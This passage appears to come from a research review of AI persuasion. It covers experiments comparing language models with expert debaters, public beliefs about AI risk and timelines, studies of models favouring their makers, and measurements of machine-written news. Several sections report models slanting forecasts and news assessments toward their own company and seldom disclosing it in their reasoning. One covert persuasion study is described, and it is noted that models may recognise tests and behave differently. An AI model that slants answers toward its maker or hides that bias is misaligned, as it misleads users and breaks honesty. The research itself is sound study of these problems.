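The most direct evidence on the volume of text comes from an experiment that forced models to write less. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations with members of the public, they moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for untrained people.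 The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The models had a large advantage in speed. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In a second study, some of the models had to match the debaters' length and pace. By then, the debaters had spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what a model would have written in their place. Unrestricted models still beat them by 4.1 points, but the restricted models tied with them, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points.

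This comes close to testing whether machine prose has an advantage of its own. The slowed-down models still wrote machine prose, but the researchers detected no advantage over the prose of skilled people. The slowed-down models were about twice as persuasive as the untrained people in the earlier study, but they probably also knew more about the issues, so that gap can't be attributed to style.

Slowing the models down reduced their checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and lowered their persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If each claim added 0.3 points, as the earlier British experiments suggested, 25 fewer claims would have lowered the effect by 7.5 points. Extra claims therefore seem to matter less when there are already many. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two studies, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and predicted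 it better than the number of words did.

Confident wording did not explain the models' lead, since adjusting for hedges and maximisers did not reduce it. The models used fewer hedges than the human persuaders, but also fewer maximisers, which is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found for Claude.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching raised the debaters' checkable claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation. This implies that they made four or five after coaching, yet they tied with models that made 12. They must have persuaded people more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by responding more closely to what the other person had said.

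Participants were also very poor at telling whether claims were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so people were apparently responding to what looked like facts.

### How long the effects last

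In the first of the large British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect of their election conversations remained after more than a month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later, most of them after about ten months. The models' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

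They also measured an effect on behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, people gave 21p more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children than people who had talked about something else. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 7p. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later. The number of facts may matter less for action than for opinion. In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act.

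According to a well-known theory of persuasion, changes of opinion caused by superficial cues fade faster than those caused by thinking about the arguments. The models' effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders, so there is no sign that they depended more on superficial cues. But the comparison is rough because so little of the human effect remained.

Liu and colleagues did not follow up with their quiz takers. Costello and colleagues immediately corrected the false beliefs they had created, as ethics required, so nobody knows how long those beliefs would have lasted. None of these experiments exposed people to the same message repeatedly over months, as a public debate does.

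### Volume or fluency

These experiments support the view that models persuade by making many claims much better than the view that they persuade by writing fluently. Models were usually more persuasive when asked to give facts, and they lost their lead over expert debaters when the length of their writing was limited. Changing the delivery without changing the argument had little effect, and the findings on confident wording conflict. An effect of ten points does not show that smooth prose distorts people's beliefs, because the conversations that produced it were full of claims that participants might never have heard before.

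But nearly all the machine text in these experiments was fluent, so fluency can't explain why some conversations persuaded people more than others, though all of them may have depended on it. Participants could get through replies of 294 words, one after another, partly because the replies were easy to read. If the same 37 claims had been written in tangled prose, participants might have stopped following by the third reply. In that case, persuasion would depend on both the volume of claims and the fluency that kept people reading them.

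Researchers could test whether fluency affects persuasion by having one model argue as usual and a second model rewrite half of its replies in clumsy prose, keeping every claim and hedge. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that the difference in persuasion would be small, so the experiment would need thousands of participants to detect it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say their data can't settle why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little evidence, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. That used to be reasonable, since someone who could produce 25 facts in favour of a policy had probably studied it, and a bad policy might not have 25 facts in its favour. A model can produce 25 for either side of almost any issue,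 so the number is now weak evidence of which side is right.

If volume works that way, the number of claims is another signal that used to take effort to produce and no longer does, like good prose. However, its effect would not count as distortion in the narrow sense, and a test that held the claims constant would not detect it.

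## What moves people's beliefs about AI

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed each person one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, not counting a placebo argument. The estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

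Small changes to the poll affected the results. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 kept them the same. Even before reading anything, people who answered by clicking a range gave substantially lower estimates than those who typed a number or used a slider. Perhaps the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made such answers look normal. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, which may only mean that they had trouble setting the slider to the same position twice.

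The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates. It suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%. Many respondents had already given a higher figure, so those who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimates.

The placebo was introduced like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was also the third worst at raising p(doom). They may have been rating the claim about music, which is reasonable, so the rating doesn't show that they couldn't tell an irrelevant remark from a case for extinction. The result mainly discredits asking people how compelling an argument is as a way to measure persuasion. One respondent gave an argument 4 out of 5 while cutting their own estimate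 of p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

Even the rankings are fragile, because two or three people answering differently could reorder the list. With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each argument, and at the average rates nine of them would raise their estimate and seven would lower it. AI Impacts ran the poll out of curiosity and did not analyse it carefully. No group answered twice without reading something in between, so part of the 1.3 points could come from being asked again.

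### Headlines, emotions and campaign messages

Larger experiments confirm that warnings about AI raise people's estimates of its dangers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a few opening lines. Others read about harms AI already causes, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

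The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about 7 and 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was equivalent to only about 3 points out of 100 and could have been chance, given how many effects the researchers tested. As in the AI Impacts poll, the answer format made a difference about as large as the effect under study. Participants in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

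Hoes and Gilardi made these headlines by having ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in content but not style. Machine-written text can therefore raise people's estimates of AI risk. But no participants read the original headlines, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT's wording contributed to the effect. The content alone may explain it, since learning that a newspaper is reporting a risk of extinction is itself a reason to take the risk more seriously.

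Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about catastrophic AI risk. Fearful appeals raised perceived risk the most, while hopeful ones increased support for regulation the most, partly by making people think that regulation would work. These effects may reflect differences in information as well as tone, because a hopeful appeal about regulation presumably has to say something about why regulation might succeed, and a fearful one can leave that out.

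People can also accept that a danger is real and do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. The tests don't distinguish between these explanations, and a test of what mobilises people is a poor guide to what they believe.

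In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 American voters, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of the 27% may think nothing can be done. Others may have given an answer they had never thought about before and would not act on.

### Telling people a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and found that people don't adopt whatever date an expert gives for AI's arrival, even though few have thought hard about AI timelines. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the survey. Three groups each read a different year, 2026, 2030 or 2060, in which experts expected AI that could replace workers in many professions to arrive. A fourth group read no date. All four groups then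 estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's.

Readers of the forecasts expected automation only slightly sooner, and their views on policies such as retraining and a basic income hardly changed. Taken together, the three forecasts made people a little more worried about losing work to technology, but only the 2060 forecast had a clear effect on its own, perhaps because the earlier dates were hard to believe.

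The dates in this experiment were 34 years apart, so the groups should have ended up with very different expectations if people simply absorbed what they read. Their resistance may have been sensible, since a short text about unnamed experts is weak evidence. It may also have been stubbornness, in which case they changed their minds too little, while critics of machine prose fear that readers change them too easily. Merely stating a date does not seem to change people's expectations much, so a polished article would have to change them through its arguments or style.

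### Changing the wording alone

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how wording alone affects beliefs about AI. The researchers edited published articles about language models, or about online systems that recommend videos and products, into two versions, one that described the technology in human terms and one that didn't. For example, the first version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

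Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of this. The questions covered losing control of AI, the value of safety testing, and whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. Which of the two wordings participants read made no substantial difference to any of these views. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". These favoured no effect, or a small one, which is more informative than simply failing to find an effect.

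Another 97 people read unedited articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's possible future power to nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially, so the survey could detect a change when there was one. The warnings differed from the other articles in evidence, argument and tone, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. The contrast still suggests that what an article argues matters much more than whether it describes AI as thinking.

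The edits also changed a little more than style. One version called recommendation systems "smart engines" and the other called them algorithms that companies use, which shifts some of the responsibility to the companies. The lack of an effect is more impressive given that difference. But human-sounding descriptions of AI differ from smooth or unhedged prose, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. The 815 remaining participants had read carefully, and laboratory work on repetition suggests that careful readers respond less to superficial features.

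### Language models as the persuaders

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models tried to talk 8,913 people out of their opinions on nine topics. Three were about AI: allowing generative AI in school lessons, using AI in sentencing and parole decisions, and replacing human drivers with self-driving cars. Each participant discussed three randomly chosen topics with a model that posed as a helpful assistant, and rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after.

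Between 41% and 63% of the conversations moved people in the intended direction, depending on the model. Shanghai AI Lab reports average shifts of 1.83 to 2.36 points, equivalent to 20 to 26 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is two or three times the usual shift in the large British experiments on politics.

The reported averages can't cover all the conversations. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had the smallest average, 1.83 points, with 41% of people moving as intended and about 28% moving the other way. For 1.83 to be the average over everyone, the 41% would have had to move an average of more than five points, and the results would then vary much more from person to person than the published spread allows. The 1.83 may cover only the people who moved as intended, in which case the average over everyone who talked to Qwen was less than half a point, or about 5 on the 0-to-100 scale.

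Even that figure may be too high, because Shanghai AI Lab describes no control group. The models always argued against a participant's first answer. Someone who carelessly clicked 9 the first time would probably give a lower answer the second time whatever the model argued, and that drop would count as persuasion.

Shanghai AI Lab says the experiment used ten models but lists results for only nine. It averages those results over all nine topics, so they don't show whether people were easier to persuade about AI in courts than about nuclear power or plastic cutlery. The three AI topics all concern how society should use the technology, not how soon powerful AI will arrive or whether it might escape control.

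No known experiment has given people human and machine versions of the same argument about AI risk or timelines, or tested whether machine-written arguments change people's timelines. The closest evidence on AI risk comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who used headlines rewritten by ChatGPT. Nothing comparable exists for timelines.

### Forecasters do not agree on the answer

If machine prose moved people's median date for AGI from 2060 to 2045, it would be hard to judge whether they had gone too far by comparing their date with expert forecasts, because experts disagree.

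Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

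Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the expert medians also give a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. Without the assumption, they imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s.

Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at 65%. Legg has used that term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, which is a much lower bar than beating most professionals in every office job. So part of the gap of two or three decades comes from different definitions, and some of it is probably a real disagreement about the pace of progress. An experiment that asked people only about "AGI" would mix the two, and participants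 might change their definition of AGI without changing their view of the future.

Estimates of AI risk also vary widely. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected estimates from 241 models, but the models are no more neutral a standard than the researchers. At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, the median attendee's estimate rose from 50% to 70%. That is further from the researchers' estimates, but it shows an error only if the researchers are right. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record on AGI to check, and that their answers depend heavily on how a survey frames the question.

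The public expects AI to advance more slowly than experts do, so text that shortens people's timelines may bring them closer to expert opinion. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes in which only 28.4% expected AGI at all, and those who did thought it was more than 20 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Before that survey closed, a test found that Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert just over three hours, about what the panel expected for the end of the year.

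The public also seems slow to react to news. The institute had superforecasters, experts and the public rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by importance. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' rating rose by 0.39 points, the experts' by 0.20, and the public's by only 0.07. If the superforecasters were right to move, people usually erred over those months by changing their views too little, and a persuasive article about AI progress might have corrected that error.

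With experts this divided, researchers who detect distortion can rarely tell which group of readers is closer to what the evidence supports.

### Weak opinions on an unfamiliar subject

Someone with little idea of when AGI will arrive should be easy to persuade, and there need be nothing wrong with that. Suppose two readers both expect AGI in 2060. Nadia has barely thought about it and could easily be 20 years out, while Tom has studied it and thinks he is probably within 5. Both read an article that argues for 2035, which is 25 years earlier. Under standard assumptions (bell-shaped uncertainty, with the article's errors independent of the reader's), each should move by

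shift = gap × s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the reader's own uncertainty in years and e is how far off she expects the article to be. If both take e to be 20 years, Nadia should move by 12.5 years and Tom by about 1.5.

Now suppose the smooth prose makes both Nadia and Tom trust the article more than they should, so they take e to be 10. Nadia moves by 20 years and Tom by 5. The prose has added 7.5 years to her shift and 3.5 to his. A reader who knows little is more open to both fair persuasion and distortion, so a large shift alone doesn't show which has happened.

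The Harvard event fits the first part of this. It consisted of a short talk by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, then a conversation that raised objections, and audience questions. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, compared 89 people's answers before and after in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*:

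| How much they already knew of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates. Newcomers also became surer of their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, against 0.3 for the audience as a whole. That is more worrying than the shift in their estimates, because an hour on a question that divides experts gives little reason for confidence. But people who already knew the arguments heard less that was new, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone held their opinions equally firmly. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group.

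Ignorance of AI is common. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and asked them to choose among three descriptions of how language models work. Only 24% chose the correct answer, that the models make predictions, which is less than the third expected from random guessing. The rest thought that the models follow fixed rules or copy the human brain.

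Yet these people did not change their minds very easily. Some of them read either a pessimistic or an optimistic three-paragraph political statement about automation and AI. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement had more effect on people who initially leaned the other way, so opinions moved closer together.

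The formula suggests how people can know little about AI and still be hard to persuade. A reader who thinks nobody can predict AI will take e to be very large and ignore a forecast, however little she knows herself. Menon and Zhang's participants may have treated the experts' dates this way. Fluent prose could matter a good deal if it made a source seem more reliable, but no experiment has tested whether readers trust an article on AI timelines more when it is well written.

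People with weak opinions can also change their answers without being persuaded. In the conversations that Hewitt and colleagues studied, individual ratings of proposals about chatbots changed by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.94 for proposals about American politics. These averages count changes in either direction, so the difference may reflect inconsistent answers, as one would expect on a subject people had never considered, rather than opinions on AI being easier to move. When asked directly, about 44% of people said the conversation had changed their views, whichever subject they had discussed.

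Experiments also make people read or discuss things they might otherwise ignore. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the shift after one openly persuasive conversation. Most voters do not count AI among their main concerns, so those with the weakest opinions about it may also be the least likely to read a long article on when AGI will arrive.

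## What language models say about AI and its makers

People who would never read a long article on AI may still ask a chatbot whether to invest in an AI company, and people who write such articles can ask chatbots for help. If the models' answers favor one view of AI, they could push both groups toward it. The companies that build the models also have an interest in how the public sees AI.

Bias is hard to detect in a single answer. Suppose a model estimates a 35% chance that the "AI bubble" will burst within five years. Nobody knows the right figure, and asking again might produce 30% or 42%, because models generate text partly at random. Researchers get around both problems by running a randomised experiment with prompts instead of participants. They change one detail that shouldn't matter, ask each version of the question many times and compare the averages. If the average is 35% when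 the user mentions one company and 30% when the user mentions another, the change of name caused the difference.

The method can't measure whether the answers are right. A model would look unbiased if it underestimated the risk of a crash by ten points whichever company the user named.

### Forecasts that depend on a company's name

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, put two such questions to six models. In "AI Bubble", a user is considering investing in Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or xAI, and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. In "AGI Tweet", the user shares a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and asks how likely any company is to reach AGI through language models by 2035. The versions of this second question differ only in which company the post tags.

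The researchers worded each question in three ways and collected 1,000 answers for every combination of model, wording and company. The table gives the change in a model's average answer, in percentage points, when the user named its own maker instead of one of the other five companies:

| Model | Chance that the bubble bursts (lower favours the company) | Chance of AGI through language models (higher favours the company) |
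|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 0 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

The Claude models favoured Anthropic, the GPT models showed no overall bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The size of the bias depended a good deal on the wording. Gemini's answers to the AGI question fell by 9.7 points in the casual version and rose by 0.4 in the formal one. Even GPT-5.5 moved by about a point in opposite directions under different wordings, so a gap of that size may come from how one sentence was worded.

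With 1,000 answers per wording, random variation in the answers hardly matters, but three wordings are a small sample of the ways people might ask. If we treat them as a random sample, the margin of error on the bubble question is about 4 points for Opus 4.7 and nearly 5 for Opus 4.8. The 6.5-point lean is larger than the margin of error, but the 3.2-point lean is smaller and could be zero.

Another weakness of the bubble question is that mentioning an investment encourages the model to assess that particular company. This seems to explain Gemini's lean against Google, since its reasoning often singled out Google's strengths and weaknesses. Gemini also gave its lowest estimates when the investment was in Anthropic, so part of Claude's lean may reflect an assessment of Anthropic that other models share. The AGI question has less of this problem because it concerns any company and the tag is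 an aside.

Claude also favoured Anthropic in a test about careers. A user with an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs more often when the offer came from Anthropic (50% of answers) than when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic (15%). This slant is in the choice of evidence, so an experiment that varied only the wording would not detect it.

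### How often the models disclosed it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Betley and colleagues checked whether a user who read it would learn of the bias. They first had to estimate how many answers were biased. Half of a model's answers about other companies fall below the median by definition. If 60% of its answers about its own maker fall below the same line, then a fifth of the answers that would have landed above it must have crossed over, which is 10% of the total. The researchers count the biased share slightly differently, as

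(share favourable with its maker named − share favourable with others) / (1 − share favourable with others),

which gives 20% here. They then gave the models the benefit of the doubt by assuming that the answers with the frankest reasoning were the biased ones.

On the bubble question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that it had affected the estimate. At most 3.2% of any model's reasoning texts included an admission of bias. On the AGI question, the models mostly did not mention a possible bias. The researchers could mostly see only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave things out. Even a disclosure like "I work for Anthropic" doesn't help readers much, because they still can't tell how far to correct the figure.

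Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. They developed most of their tests by trying them on Claude first, which probably makes Claude look worse than it would on tests built around another model. A model with no measurable bias may also have no preference for its maker, and other preferences could still affect its answers.

### Bad news about their makers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested a more obvious conflict of interest. They gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. Their 25 questions included whether the story was accurate, whether the user should cancel a subscription and whether the company needed new leaders. Other models then scored how favourable each reply was to the company.

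Comparing a model's scores for stories about its maker with its scores for other stories would be misleading, because some companies have had worse scandals than others and some models are more favorable to every company. Suppose a model's replies score 38 out of 100 for stories about its maker and 40 for the rest, which looks impartial. If other companies' models score 30 and 40 on the same two sets of stories, the first model has been 8 points too favorable to its maker. Finke and Casper use a statistical model to make this kind of correction for every story and every language model.

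On that scale, xAI's models favoured their maker by 15 points, DeepSeek's by 8, Anthropic's by 5 and OpenAI's by 4. The models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable favouritism. One of the most extreme replies, from Grok 4.3, concerned a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. The reply advised the user to change nothing and credited xAI for responding quickly.

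OpenAI's models favoured their maker slightly here but not in the forecasts. Perhaps this preference appears when a question is directly about a company's conduct, but not when the company is only mentioned in passing. However, the questions were not a sample of what people normally ask. Several included an instruction to commit to one answer, and one was worded to suggest that the story might matter less than it sounded.

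Claude models also seemed more sceptical of bad news about Anthropic. A keyword search suggested that they questioned whether a story was real in 22% of replies about Anthropic and 9% of replies about other companies. A model may reasonably doubt a story about events after its training ended, but correcting for this hardly changed the estimates of favouritism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were the only models that sometimes volunteered that the story concerned their own maker and advised the user to be sceptical.

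### A high opinion of AI

Whether models oversell AI in general matters more for public debate than whether they favour one company. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for the five best options in investment, study, careers and startups, using questions that didn't mention AI. In the latest version of the study, which covers 11 models, AI appeared in about three quarters of the lists, nearly always at the top. This result is hard to call a bias because such questions have no agreed answer. Asking for the most promising option "right now" also invites the answer "AI", which might be good advice.

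The researchers compared language models' salary estimates with US government records of employers' applications to hire foreign workers. In the records, AI jobs paid 2.66% more than other jobs matched by occupation, place and industry. When the researchers swapped only the job titles, an AI title raised the models' estimates by 10.17%.

The swap replaced the whole title, so some of the increase may come from words other than "AI". But the models also overestimated how many students complete AI degree programmes, by 28% more than for similar computing programmes. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the difference was about 15%.

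These results concern pay and popularity. Someone can think AI jobs pay very well and still expect AGI to be 50 years away, so the study does not show that models' AI timelines are too short. The edits to students' essays on self-driving cars may suggest a similar enthusiasm for the technology, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

### Close agreement on existential risk

Models do not play down the danger that AI will destroy humanity. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the median estimate from 241 models was twice the median among AI researchers, though below the researchers' mean. The models' estimates also varied much less, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

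Newer models' answers were even closer to one another than older models' were. The figures rose with price, from about 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for a typical expensive one. The expensive models may be more capable and identify more dangers, but price is only a rough guide to ability.

The models probably agree for a simpler reason. Many of them may be repeating the same published figures, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A reader who asks three chatbots and gets 8%, 10% and 12% could count one source three times, like the reader of the five rewritten articles. She could then become too sure of a figure that experts disagree about, even if 10% turns out to be a sensible estimate.

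That would be less of a problem if chatbots included their uncertainty in their answers. The models gave a range with each estimate, but only because the prompt asked for one. The study used a single English prompt and required answers in a fixed format, so it doesn't show what a chatbot would write about the risk in an ordinary conversation.

High salaries and a 10% risk of catastrophe are both consistent with treating AI as unusually important. An earlier version of *Pro-AI Bias* found some support for this in 12 models whose internal workings are open to researchers. It compared each model's embedding of "Artificial Intelligence" with its embeddings of phrases about academic subjects. On average, AI was closer than any of 13 other fields both to positive phrases like "The leading academic discipline" and to negative ones like "The most disappointing academic discipline". This measure is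 crude, because some phrases are close to nearly everything, but it suggests that AI is prominent in these models whether the context is praise or blame.

### Where the slant comes from

Training text could explain much of the general enthusiasm, since models learn from writing that often presents AI as a source of growth and wealth. It could also explain the 10%. It is a weaker explanation for why Claude raises its forecast for AGI when a post tags Anthropic, while GPT does not raise its forecast when a post tags OpenAI.

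*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives more than with those of competitors. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference switched to the new identity. Favourable text about one company can't produce a preference that changes with the identity a model is given. However, word associations are very different from forecasts, and the two may not share a mechanism.

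Companies also shape their models after initial training. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", which describes the company's mission and calls Claude central to its commercial success. As Betley and colleagues point out, the document also tells Claude not to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping people, so the lean is probably unintended. OpenAI's equivalent document rules out treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself, which may be why its models showed no lean in the forecasts.

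Finke and Casper say that some companies may make their models loyal on purpose, that loyalty may be a side effect of training, or that a model may develop the goal of protecting its maker by itself. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In at least one case, someone interfered deliberately, though not necessarily the company's leaders. In 2025, xAI's head of engineering acknowledged that a change to Grok's standing instructions had blocked sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

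Some of the models' optimism about AI may be accurate. AI has advanced quickly, and a model whose training ended months ago may even underestimate it. The salary test addresses this objection by comparing the models' premium with a real one. No such benchmark exists for AGI forecasts, so researchers can't tell whether the models' forecasts are too optimistic overall. Even without a benchmark, though, the tag on a post should make no difference.

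### Newer models

Several of the tested models are already out of date. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in the table above, with Opus 5 in July 2026. In June it released Sonnet 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in *Corporate Loyalty*. OpenAI and Google have also released successors to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

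The bias may be shrinking. Four companies' models showed favouritism in *Corporate Loyalty*, and the newest model from each showed the least, although most of the differences were small enough to be chance. Newer models may also be better at recognising tests and behave differently in them. In the forecasts, Opus 4.7 favoured Anthropic more than Opus 4.6 did, so the decline is not steady. The preference for AI itself has persisted in newer models. Trabelsi and colleagues found inflated salaries for AI jobs in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and again in later ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

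### From a slanted answer to a changed belief

None of these studies measured whether the slant changes what readers believe. The researchers analysed the models' answers but did not show them to users, and Trabelsi and colleagues leave the effect on users' decisions to future work.

A single forecast probably has little effect. If Claude's answer is 3 points lower because the user mentioned Anthropic, and she moves her estimate halfway to Claude's, she ends up 1.5 points lower than she otherwise would. Velez's eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot also suggests that a hidden slant has little effect.

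But that chatbot made its argument only when the subject came up naturally. Someone who asks how likely the bubble is to burst may have no estimate of her own, so she could adopt most of the model's answer. A slanted assistant might also influence people who use it to write about AI and, through them, their readers.

Researchers could measure the direct effect on readers with the answers that Betley and colleagues have already collected. They would take Opus 4.7's replies to users who asked about the bubble and mentioned either Anthropic or another company, remove the company names, show the replies to people and ask for their own estimates. The estimates in the two sets of replies differ by 6.5 points on average. If readers moved about halfway toward the estimate they read, a study would need roughly 2,000 people to detect the difference reliably.

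## Machine-written text in the public debate on AI

In the summer of 2025, about one in eleven new articles on American newspapers' websites contained machine-written text, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles machine-written and another 3.9% a mixture of human and machine writing.

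Later counts with Pangram's software cover other kinds of text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study from the Pew Research Center, checked a random sample of 10,000 web pages. For the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, counted a month of guest columns in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports Pangram's own count of company announcements on the distribution service PR Newswire. The table shows how much of each kind of text the software flagged as wholly or partly machine-written:

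| Kind of text | Period | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All newspaper articles | June–September 2025 | 9.1% |
| Newspaper articles on science and technology | June–September 2025 | 16.1% |
| News in the three national papers | June–September 2025 | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces in the three national papers | June–September 2025 | 4.6% |
| Guest columns in the three national papers | July–August 2026 | 16% |
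| English-language web pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Press releases on PR Newswire | June 2026 | 48% |

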